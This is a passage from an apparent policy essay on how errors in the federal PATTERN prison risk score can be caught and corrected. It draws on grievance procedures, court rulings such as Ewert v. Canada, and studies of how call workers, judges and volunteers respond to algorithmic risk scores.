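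A missing certificate is a little harder to deal with if the prisoner earned it at a previous prison. The current warden may not have the class records, and staff at the old prison have no grievance to answer. A regional or central official can ask both prisons, which is one reason to have appeals. If the prisoner still has a copy of the certificate after the transfer, using that would usually be quicker.

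Facts from the presentence report are still harder to challenge, because even the sentencing court cannot correct the report after sentencing. Wardens may be reluctant to set aside what a probation officer wrote, but a review board would be no better placed to do so unless Congress or the Bureau gave it that authority.

The system starts to fail when the mistake is in the official rules. Suppose a prisoner had complained in early 2020, when PATTERN's scoring sheets still contained errors, that his category was wrong. A conscientious warden would have checked the score against the official sheet and found that it matched, because the mistake was in the sheet. The regional and central offices could have repeated the check just as carefully and confirmed the same error.

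Disputes about definitions, such as Conley's over "crime of violence", can end the same way. Staff can check whether an offense is on the Bureau's list of violent offenses, but they can't decide whether it belongs there.

Grievance officials have even less power over the tool's weights. A lawyer in the central office has neither the release data needed to test an objection to the weights nor the authority to act on it, and could at most send the objection to the Justice Department. A review board that considered one file at a time would also lack the data and authority, so this is not a reason to prefer a board to the grievance system.

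Grievances about omitted information fall somewhere in between. A grievance asking for a lower score because of a stroke will fail, since the score has no item for it. But the warden who receives the grievance also decides petitions for exceptions, and could tell the prisoner to file one. If the warden refused the petition, the prisoner could presumably file a grievance about the refusal, though the same warden would have to answer it before the regional office saw it.

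### What is peculiar to scores

A grievance has to state what is wrong. A prisoner who is refused medical care can do that easily, but one who is told only his risk category may not know which of PATTERN's fifteen items to dispute. If he complains that his score is too high, the warden can accurately reply that the software calculated it from his record. Krent and Rucker's plan to adapt the grievance procedure, with disclosure of the facts and a brief appearance before the warden, would solve much of this problem.

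A new score may also well replace the disputed one before the central office rules on a prisoner's final appeal. The Bureau is supposed to reassess prisoners at least every six months. The officials' deadlines for the three formal grievance stages add up to 90 days, or 160 with extensions, not counting the time the prisoner takes to write each appeal. Marcus Stroud, a prisoner in Connecticut, told The Marshall Project that even someone who makes no procedural mistakes can wait up to six months for a final reply.

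Officials might then treat the complaint as settled, particularly if the new category is low. But the old category can still block the use of credits, so the prisoner would need to ask on the original form for a corrected record, a new score for the old date, and the return of any lost credits. If he asks only for "correction of the date", the warden can grant the grievance in full and the prisoner may still be unable to use his credits.

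Because assessments are repeated, a prisoner who misses the 20-day deadline can try again after the next score. The wrong date would by then have affected another assessment, so he could reasonably argue that the deadline had restarted. A woman who misses the deadline for complaining about a single assault cannot make that argument.

The grievance system could also help reveal errors that recur across prisons, though it isn't set up to do so. SENTRY already stores each grievance's subject, outcome and up to five reason codes. If the Bureau added codes for individual PATTERN items, it could see if a prison kept losing certificates. The existing codes are often too vague for this. Nam-Sonenstein had to discard entries such as "see remarks" and "resubmit appeal" before counting the reasons.

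### PATTERN in the courts

A prisoner who completes every stage can go to court, but the PATTERN cases that have reached judgment mostly concern the tool's design. Frank Delorenzo's case is the fullest example. He was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery. His general score fell from 68 in April 2022 to 55 a year later, the lowest score in the high category. He calculated that even if he took every available program before his release, he could get no lower than medium. He went through the grievance system and filed his petition in November 2023.

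He claimed that the department had wrongly classed his offense as violent and that the Bureau had not given him enough programs or rewards for completing them. He also claimed that PATTERN relied too heavily on facts he could not change and did not give him the "meaningful opportunity" to lower his risk category that the First Step Act requires. The Western District of Virginia considered all four claims and dismissed the petition in September 2025.

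On the first claim, Delorenzo cited a Supreme Court decision about the meaning of "crime of violence" in a firearms law. The judge replied that PATTERN has its own list of violent offenses, chosen because people convicted of them are more likely to reoffend, and that Delorenzo's offense was on it. The five points were therefore correct. This is the only part of the judgment where the judge checked an item on his score. Winning this claim would not have been enough, because without those points his general score would have been 50, which is still medium.

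On the second claim, which was central to his complaint, the judge held that Delorenzo had a meaningful opportunity because his score had already fallen by 13 points and a drop of one more point would make him medium risk. The judge wrote that the Act promises prisoners a chance to lower their risk category, not to shorten their sentence. This reading follows the words of the statute, but the opportunity is of little use to Delorenzo, since medium-risk prisoners normally can't use their credits either.

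The third claim failed because the Act tells the Bureau to reassess prisoners on factors "including" ones that can change, which allows factors that cannot change as well. The judge also relied on a validation study of 32,804 men released in 2017 and 2018, in which 79.6% of those at high general risk reoffended within three years, compared with 10.5% of those at minimum risk. On the last claim, he deferred to the Bureau's discretion over programs and incentives.

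The judgment cites other courts that had reached the same conclusions. In *Green v. Hudson* (2024), the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals accepted that PATTERN may include facts that don't change, and a West Virginia district court agreed in *Feagin v. F.C.I. Beckley Warden* (2025). A Maryland district court rejected the "meaningful opportunity" argument in *Swan v. Rokosky* (2025), and that prisoner appealed.

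The prisoners lost on these points because of how the courts interpreted the statute, so a better grievance system would not have helped them. The rulings do not show that courts would refuse to correct a wrong date. Cases like that may be missing from the reports because staff fixed the mistake, the prisoner gave up, or a new assessment arrived first. Litigation is also too slow to be much use for correcting such mistakes. Delorenzo lost his petition 22 months after filing it, which was long enough for at least three further assessments.

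### A score the court did not examine

A Massachusetts case shows how a challenge to a score can fail without anyone deciding whether the score is right. Jose Rodriguez was serving life for a rape he committed at 16. At a 2019 hearing, the state's parole board considered his score on the LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory), a commercial tool that assigns points for 54 factors. The board then denied him parole for the fourth time.

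In the *Appellant Rodriguez Brief* (2022), Rodriguez argued that the parole board's risk tool was unsuitable for people who had offended as juveniles, and that the board gave applicants only heavily redacted summaries, so they could not challenge the results. Winters and Fitzgerald, writing for an advocacy group in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Appellant*, pointed out that people sentenced to life as juveniles are usually older than other parole applicants, and older people reoffend less. They inferred that the tool probably overstates the risk such people pose. They had no study of the tool's accuracy for this group, and the secrecy they complained of made such a study harder to do.

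The board answered that Rodriguez's case did not raise the question of how the tool works for juvenile offenders, because he had also committed two sex offenses as an adult while he was a fugitive.

The state's highest court settled neither point. In *Jose Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board*, decided in September 2022, it held that its review was limited to whether the board had taken account of Rodriguez's youth at the time of the crime. The court found that the board had done so and that the argument about the tool fell "outside the scope of our review". It added that prisoners in the state have no federal due process rights in parole applications, and left open whether the state constitution gives them any. It also held that a juvenile offender serving life is entitled to this kind of court review for only one denial of parole.

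Rodriguez had a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal to the state's highest court. Most federal prisoners who dispute a PATTERN score have none of these. But no one in that process was responsible for deciding whether Rodriguez's score was sound. Adding appeals to a grievance system will not help if each official can say that the score is someone else's responsibility.

### Eighteen years in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned a prisoner who had used the grievance system early on. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada had used psychological and statistical tools to assess whether he was a psychopath and how likely he was to reoffend. The results influenced his security classification, his requests for escorted leave and whether the service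 would recommend parole. He objected that researchers had developed the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

He filed the first of several grievances in April 2000. The service conceded that there were open questions and that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an opinion from an independent body, but never did. In June 2005 it closed his grievance, saying it was reviewing its assessment tools and would take no further action until it finished.

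The promise of a review had ended Ewert's grievance, and he challenged that outcome in the Federal Court. The court ruled against him in 2007, partly because the service's review was under way, and an appeals court agreed in 2008 that his challenge was premature. There was no evidence that the service ever completed the research.

He began a new case against five of the tools. A trial judge ruled for him in 2015 and barred the service from using their results on him, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2016. In June 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favor on one point, by seven votes to two. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate. The majority held that test results count as information, and that the service had broken the law by relying on the tools for years without investigating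 a credible doubt about them.

The dissenting judges thought this duty covered only factual records, such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and courses taken. In their view, a prisoner who objected to how officials made decisions should file a grievance and then ask a court to review the result. This neatly separates input errors from model errors, but Ewert had followed almost exactly the path they recommended.

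The majority acknowledged that courts should normally refuse this kind of ruling when a grievance procedure offers an adequate alternative. They made an exception because Ewert had already tried the grievance procedure without success. They said he should not have to start again almost two decades after his first complaint.

Ewert's victory was narrow. He had not proved that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, so his constitutional claims failed. His own expert said any bias could be tolerable or profound. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, observes that Ewert had little direct evidence of bias and argued instead that the service had to produce the research. The court declared that the service had breached its duty and said it must at least study the tools to keep using them. It did not overturn any decision about Ewert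 himself or restore the trial judge's ban.

An American prisoner could not simply repeat Ewert's argument against PATTERN, because the yearly tests already compare demographic groups. In those tests, the general scale also understates Native American men's risk relative to white men's, contrary to Ewert's concern. The handling of his grievance is a closer parallel, because the officials who answered it could see that the question was serious but could not do the research themselves and had no deadline for getting it done.

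The ruling did not quickly settle matters in Canada either. According to Indigenous Watchdog, the country's prison ombudsman recommended that in 2019–20 the service respond publicly to the judgment and have independent experts test every risk tool it used on Indigenous prisoners. In 2022 the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* reported that nobody had validated the Custody Rating Scale, which the service uses to set security levels, since 2012. The scale was not one of the five tools Ewert had challenged, but it raised the same concern, as Indigenous and Black prisoners were entering custody at higher security levels at twice the average rate of others. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the government accepted the audit's recommendations and the service was working with outside experts to examine the scale. The ombudsman's 2023–24 annual report shows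 that it was still assessing the service's "(in)actions" since *Ewert* and was also reviewing whether the service's grievance system complied with the rules (Office of the Correctional Investigator, 2024).

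## Do people notice when a score is wrong?

An official with full authority to correct a score still has to notice that it is wrong. Automation bias can get in the way, and so can algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it predicts better than the person using it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments or examining patients, where there is a fact to be found. They have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasts, such as predicting sales, where even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong.

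A review of a PATTERN score could involve both a diagnostic task, such as checking the date of an incident report, and a forecast, such as judging how far a stroke lowers a man's risk. A reviewer who has just seen PATTERN produce a wrong score from a wrong date may then trust it too little.

### A fault at a child abuse hotline

It would be unethical to deliberately show officials false scores while they make serious decisions, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once showed its workers false scores by accident. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about earlier child welfare cases, criminal justice involvement, public benefits and the like to compute a score from 1 to 20.

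One statistical model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a mandatory flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

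Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software's database queries were returning zero when there was something to count, so a family with several earlier cases could appear to have none. The records themselves were right, so this was a scoring error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker had seen with one recomputed later from the county's records. The comparison is slightly imprecise because records change as a case develops. If staff later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser, the recomputed score could differ even though the software had worked properly. The researchers thought such changes affected scores much less than the faulty queries did.

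The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, analyzed the fault again in a longer working paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They say it builds on the 2020 paper with more robust statistics and a fuller analysis of race and poverty. Both papers cover the same county, fault and months, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. They select calls somewhat differently, so their percentages should not be mixed. Workers investigated about 45% of calls after the launch by the 2020 count and 57% by the later one.

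The working paper covers 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017 in which the worker saw a score and was free to decide. By its count, the displayed score was too low in 53% of these calls, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most of the errors were small, but the fault hid the mandatory flag on 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had one and wrongly flagged 41 others.

### What the call workers did

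Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others, which suggests that workers weren't relying only on the displayed score. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

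Missing flags also made little difference. Workers investigated calls that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence that people notice errors is weaker for scores that were too high, the ones prisoners would dispute. In the 2020 paper, workers treated calls with inflated scores much like correctly scored ones, but investigated them less often in the highest range of displayed scores. The working paper compares calls with the same recomputed score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 19% higher when the displayed score was too high. The inflated score may have swayed the workers, but these calls may also have been riskier than their recomputed scores indicated, since the investigated families were no less likely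 than others to need services.

The two papers differ most over the wrongly flagged calls. In 2020 the researchers reported that workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They concluded that workers were more likely to override a mistaken flag. However, the wrongly flagged calls had lower true scores, so workers might have investigated fewer of them even if the flag influenced every decision.

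In the working paper, Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation compared with no flag, and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. With only 41 mistakenly flagged calls, neither result met their threshold for statistical significance. They treat the results as a hint of automation bias, but stand by their finding that workers avoided being misled by low scores.

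Caution may explain the difference. Missing an abused child is usually a worse mistake than investigating a safe home, so a cautious call worker has a reason to disregard a low score. If caution explains much of the Allegheny County result, that result may not apply to a prisoner who says his score is too high, because a cautious warden has no such reason to disregard a high score.

The errors were also not random, since the researchers could partly predict from the characteristics of a case how far off its score would be. When a query fails and returns zero, the score is wrong only if the true count was higher, so the understated scores probably belonged largely to families with longer histories, whose calls would have worried an experienced worker anyway. Because nobody visited the families whose calls went uninvestigated, the study can't show how many of the decisions not to investigate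 were mistakes.

In a 2012 study, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl examined how Maryland judges responded when people had miscalculated the sentences that official guidelines recommended. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize the results, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenses, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. This is the reverse of the pattern in Allegheny County and more encouraging for prisoners. It suggests that which errors people correct depends on the decision and on who is making it.

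### Correcting a decision without finding the error

The call workers made many corrective overrides, meaning that they departed from the tool when the displayed score was miscalculated, but they did not necessarily know about the miscalculation. Neither paper reports that they found the fault, although the score was wrong in more than three-quarters of the calls. A worker who heard a frightening account on the phone could send an investigator without wondering why the score was only 12.

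Corrective overrides were enough at the hotline, where the worker's decision settled what happened next. A warden who grants a petition despite a miscalculated score has also made a corrective override, but the error can still affect the prisoner's next assessment. A review board would therefore have to identify the error in the score.

The call workers also had several advantages over someone reviewing a prison file. The caller could tell them things that no database held. They could open the county's records and see the earlier cases that the tool had counted as zero. A supervisor had to approve some decisions. Many workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether newer staff would have done as well.

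Access to the records is probably the most important of these advantages, but it may be of little use to a prison reviewer. The hotline's software was misreading accurate records, so a worker who opened them saw the correct information. When a clerk enters the wrong date for an incident report in SENTRY, a reviewer who looks there will find the same wrong date that PATTERN used, and only the original report would show the mistake.

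The call workers, though, had to spot an unexpected fault among thousands of calls, and nobody told them where to look. A prisoner who has seen the facts behind his score can tell the reviewer which item he disputes, which makes the reviewer's task much easier.

Some questionable inputs would be hard to spot even with the documents. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial risk assessment, 48 of them in Virginia, where court officers help judges decide whom to release before trial. One item on Virginia's tool is whether a defendant is employed, which the officers' training defines as working at least 20 hours a week or being a primary caregiver. One officer told her he did not care whether a job was on the tax records, because he thought the point was whether the person's time had some structure. A stricter officer could reach a different answer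 for the same defendant, and anyone reading the score later would see only the points.

Riley found that officers sometimes changed a tool's recommendation openly, with written reasons, and sometimes shaped the facts that went into it without leaving a record. Her interviews can't show how often this happens. PATTERN relies on a database instead of a new interview, so staff have less opportunity to shape the facts, though they still use discretion when they write up incidents.

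### Volunteers and a working tool

Experiments let researchers control what people see, but they usually use volunteers instead of officials. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The 554 participants whose answers they used each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants who had been released before trial. They estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant had been arrested again or had failed to appear in court. About half also saw the estimate of a risk tool that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts.

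Participants earned more for better estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the defendant was arrested or failed to appear, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 80% would score 0.96 if y was 1 and 0.36 if y was 0. A false positive here is a defendant who was not arrested and did not fail to appear, but whose estimated probability was at least 50%.

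| Who made the estimate | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool's estimate | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the tool's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better when they saw the tool's estimate, but most would have done even better by copying it. Over their 25 cases, 24% of those who saw it beat the tool and 64% did worse. Their absolute scores were also unimpressive. A person who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.75. In the larger dataset from which the profiles came, 29.8% of defendants were arrested or failed to appear. If the profiles had a similar rate, a person who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, roughly the same as people who saw the tool's estimate.

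Participants were also poor judges of how well they and the tool were doing. The more confident they were in their estimates, the worse those estimates tended to be. Each person saw a different sample of defendants, so the tool did very well for some participants and badly for others, but their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its performance on the cases they saw.

They also used it unevenly. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimate, it pulled their answers upward about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff discretion kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the county's screening tool alone would have made it. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool's launch, workers investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. Choosing the same number of calls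 by displayed score alone would have made those figures 66% and 51%.

The experiment shows that people can't reliably tell a good forecast from a bad one, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a wrong fact. The tool's estimates came from correct data, so there were no miscalculated scores to catch. Apart from race and gender, participants saw only the five facts the tool already used, such as age and prior arrests. They had no caller on the line or original documents to check. They were most like a board member who rereads a PATTERN scoring sheet and tries to decide whether the total feels right.

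### What a score does to the decision

A more accurate estimate of risk doesn't guarantee a better decision, because it is often only one consideration. A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial must also weigh the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether seeing a score changes how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it.

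The experiment had 2,140 lay participants, also from Mechanical Turk. Some considered whether to detain defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Within each group, some saw a tool's risk estimate and some did not. Some made decisions, while others only estimated the risk. Green and Chen gave these two tasks to different people because asking someone to estimate risk would have made them think about it more when they decided. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed the risk was.

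People who saw the score detained 42.1% of defendants, compared with 44.5% for people who didn't see it. But their decisions depended more on perceived risk. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, showing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. At a perceived risk of 60%, it raised the chance by 8.7 points. In simulations, this greater weight on risk made the gap between Black and white detention rates 1.9 points wider than it would have been if the score had only changed people's estimates of risk.

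In the loan decisions, the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led people to approve many more loans. But they rejected about as many as before, because the score had also made them less willing to accept a given level of risk. They did not seem to realize this, since participants who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

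The participants were not officials, and no applicant lost a real loan. The estimates of perceived risk came from other people, so they may not match what each decision-maker thought. With those reservations, the result bears more on the warden's petition than on the correction of records, because correcting a wrong date doesn't require anyone to balance competing values. A petition depends partly on the prisoner's good-faith effort, and a warden who has just read a high score may give that effort less attention without noticing.

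### Blame and recommendations

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 real bail decisions by Kentucky judges between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that time, a points-based tool classed defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and court officers could tell the judge the category by phone. In June 2011, a new law also recommended that judges not require money for the release of low- or moderate-risk defendants. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the tool calculated risk.

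With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk category, which suggests that scores affect them in other ways than by telling them about risk.

Albright also looked at cases just below 14 points, the score at which a defendant became high risk and the recommendation stopped. Judges had already been somewhat more lenient with defendants just below that line, and the difference grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law took effect. Part of this increase may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk category when doing so had been optional. She estimates that judges had already been using the category in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases,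 the recommendation itself raised the share of lenient decisions near the line by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

Her explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame. If a judge releases someone without bail and police arrest that person again, the release looks like a mistake. If the legislature recommended the release, the judge can share the blame. The strongest evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

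The data do not record what judges were thinking, so they are consistent with the blame explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have wanted to do what the legislature asked. The data also cover less than three months before the law, compared with two years after it. Judges could still disagree with the law's recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, and they required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

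In a federal prison, the risk category can protect a warden from blame for refusing a petition. If Albright is right, a board's finding might change a warden's decision even if it gave the warden no new information. An explicit recommendation to grant the petition would probably have more effect than a neutral note about what the score omits. But a warden who followed a mistaken recommendation would also be protected from blame, so this would help only if the board were right more often than the warden.

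### Whether reviewers should see the score first

One precaution is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from three studies, published in 2021 and 2022, of ways to stop people from relying too much or too little on a computer, such as asking for their own decision before showing them the recommendation.

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, some participants explained how they had used the tool. Of these, 58 said they made their own judgment first and then took the tool's estimate into account, while 79 said they started from the estimate and adjusted it. Both groups earned an average reward of 0.79. The ten who said they copied the tool completely earned the most, averaging 0.81. These results give no sign that judging first made people more accurate, but participants chose their own approach and described it afterwards,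 so the experiment did not test which order works better.

Judging before seeing the score may also make forecasts worse. People who never saw the tool's estimate made the worst predictions in that experiment, so a reviewer who commits to an unaided guess may start from a poor number and then defend it. It is unclear whether hiding the score would help a board decide if a stroke makes a man safe to release.

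The case for delay is stronger when the dispute is about the record, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess. The board could work from the original incident report, the certificate and the scoring guide, and fill in its own scoring sheet before seeing the Bureau's. Hiding the Bureau's sheet matters because a neat list of facts can discourage people from checking the sources. If the screen in the Allegheny case had shown the facts behind each score, workers might have spotted the zeros, but the Allegheny researchers raise the possibility that workers would have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

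The board's members would know that a man who asks for a review almost certainly dislikes his category. But they would not need to know whether his general score was 40 or 54, or how many points the Bureau had given him for each item. Once they had finished their own sheet, a clerk could compare it with the Bureau's and mark every line that differed. This would reveal the wrong date even if no member had suspected it.

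## Do departures from the score improve decisions?

After a reviewer has confirmed the facts and the arithmetic, a prisoner can still argue that the score leaves out something important about him. A man rated medium risk might point to a stroke, a new marriage or a course that PATTERN doesn't count. To grant him an exception, someone has to predict that he is less likely to reoffend than other men with his score. Much of the evidence on how well people make such predictions comes from bail decisions, where judges often see a tool's recommendation and can override it.

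### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers learn whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again only if a judge releases him. Suppose a judge and a tool would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but agree on only 70 of them. The judge makes the decision, so her 80 are released. Twelve of them miss court or are arrested again, including nine of the 70 whom the tool would also have released. The other ten defendants the tool would have released are in jail. The tool's choices would have led to nine failures, fewer than the judge's 12, if none of those ten had missed court or been arrested again, and to 19 if all of them had.

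Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can leave the answer almost entirely uncertain. In a study of 62 bail judges, described below, the share who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the people they jailed. A study can't settle the question by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because that implies the judges had no good reason for jailing those people in particular, and whether they had one is what the study is supposed to test.

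Judges may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a sentencing judge may also want to punish or deter. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence has therefore not necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail decisions are a better test of judges' predictions because the law in some places lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

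### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, all of whom had the highest score for a new arrest.

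The report included facts that the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. They often disagreed with the tool. Of the defendants it would have detained, 54% got out before trial, and of those it would have released, 12% stayed in jail.

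A lenient judge will release more high-risk people than a strict one, even if both forecast equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. They then subtracted the tool's misconduct rate from the judge's, so a positive difference meant that the judge had picked worse than the tool. The misconduct rate was the share of people out of jail who missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended.

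The researchers still had to estimate how the people in jail would have behaved if released. Judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined who heard which case, and judges working at similar times saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone up to a given score, so the researchers could observe almost all the outcomes for that group. For each score, they plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone with that score had been released.

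The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. The researchers repeated the exercise at other scores, which let them estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's actual release rate.

On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

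The claim about random choice is much less certain than the headline 90% figure, which has a standard error of six percentage points. The standard error on the random-choice share is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The researchers also warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show how well a particular judge performed.

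Citywide, 15.9% of released defendants missed court or had a new arrest, compared with the 14.7% the researchers would expect if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been out. For every thousand defendants, there would have been roughly 147 cases instead of 132, so holding 170 people prevented an estimated 15 cases. The margin of error is wide enough that the jailed defendants could have been somewhat riskier than those released, but the estimate provides little evidence that they were.

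The main result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It also held for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. Judges' performance was not just a matter of luck, since those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

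Part of the judges' poor record, however, comes from money bail. The study counted a defendant as jailed if he couldn't pay the bail the judge had set, so a judge who meant to release a defendant but misjudged what he could afford would appear to have overridden the tool. The weaker judges set money bail more often, and did particularly badly when they did. A prison review board would not have to guess how much money a prisoner could raise, so this problem would not arise in a dispute over PATTERN.

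### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers split them into two groups. The stronger group included anyone with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the tool, so it was broader than the headline 10%. The misconduct rate under these judges' decisions was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the rate for the other group was 3.5 points above it.

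The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The two groups also had similar experience, politics and demographic characteristics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only statistically significant result in eight comparisons, and one such result in eight could easily occur by chance.

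The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the tool omitted. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each group's decisions from only the facts the tool used. For both groups, the predicted decisions were slightly worse than the tool's. The weaker judges' actual decisions were worse still, but the stronger judges' were better than predicted, so whatever else the stronger judges considered was helping them.

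The reports gave some clues about what helped and what did not. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people whose report contained a serious warning, although both facts did predict misconduct. They were also less likely to order treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

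Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, their release rate for other people fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Judges could learn almost nothing about the next defendants from that case, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

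The researchers also asked the judges what mattered to them when they set money bail. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, while the stronger ones put more on drug use and ability to pay. These answers fit the decisions in the court records, though people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately.

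The study suggests that a prison board could improve on a score by using information the score omits, but that most people given such information will misuse it. The useful facts were not especially obscure, since a judge mainly had to pay attention to a documented warning and ignore a missing telephone number. This supports requiring a clear connection between a fact and the risk of reoffending, but the requirement may not prevent misuse, because many of the judges presumably thought they had seen such a connection.

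### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, a court official in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of hearings, which let researchers test the effect of introducing a score. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The official can require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

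Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted a signature bond as a false negative if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as a false positive if the person would have done neither on a signature bond.

Random assignment solves part of the missing-outcome problem. The two halves contain similar defendants, so about the same number in each would behave on a signature bond. If showing the PSA leads to five more signature bonds for people who then behave, it must have prevented five false positives. Researchers can work out that number without knowing what anyone given cash bail would have done.

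The official disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and about 25% after seeing it. But showing the PSA made little difference to either kind of error. The decisions were no more accurate, and the official was no better at choosing when to override.

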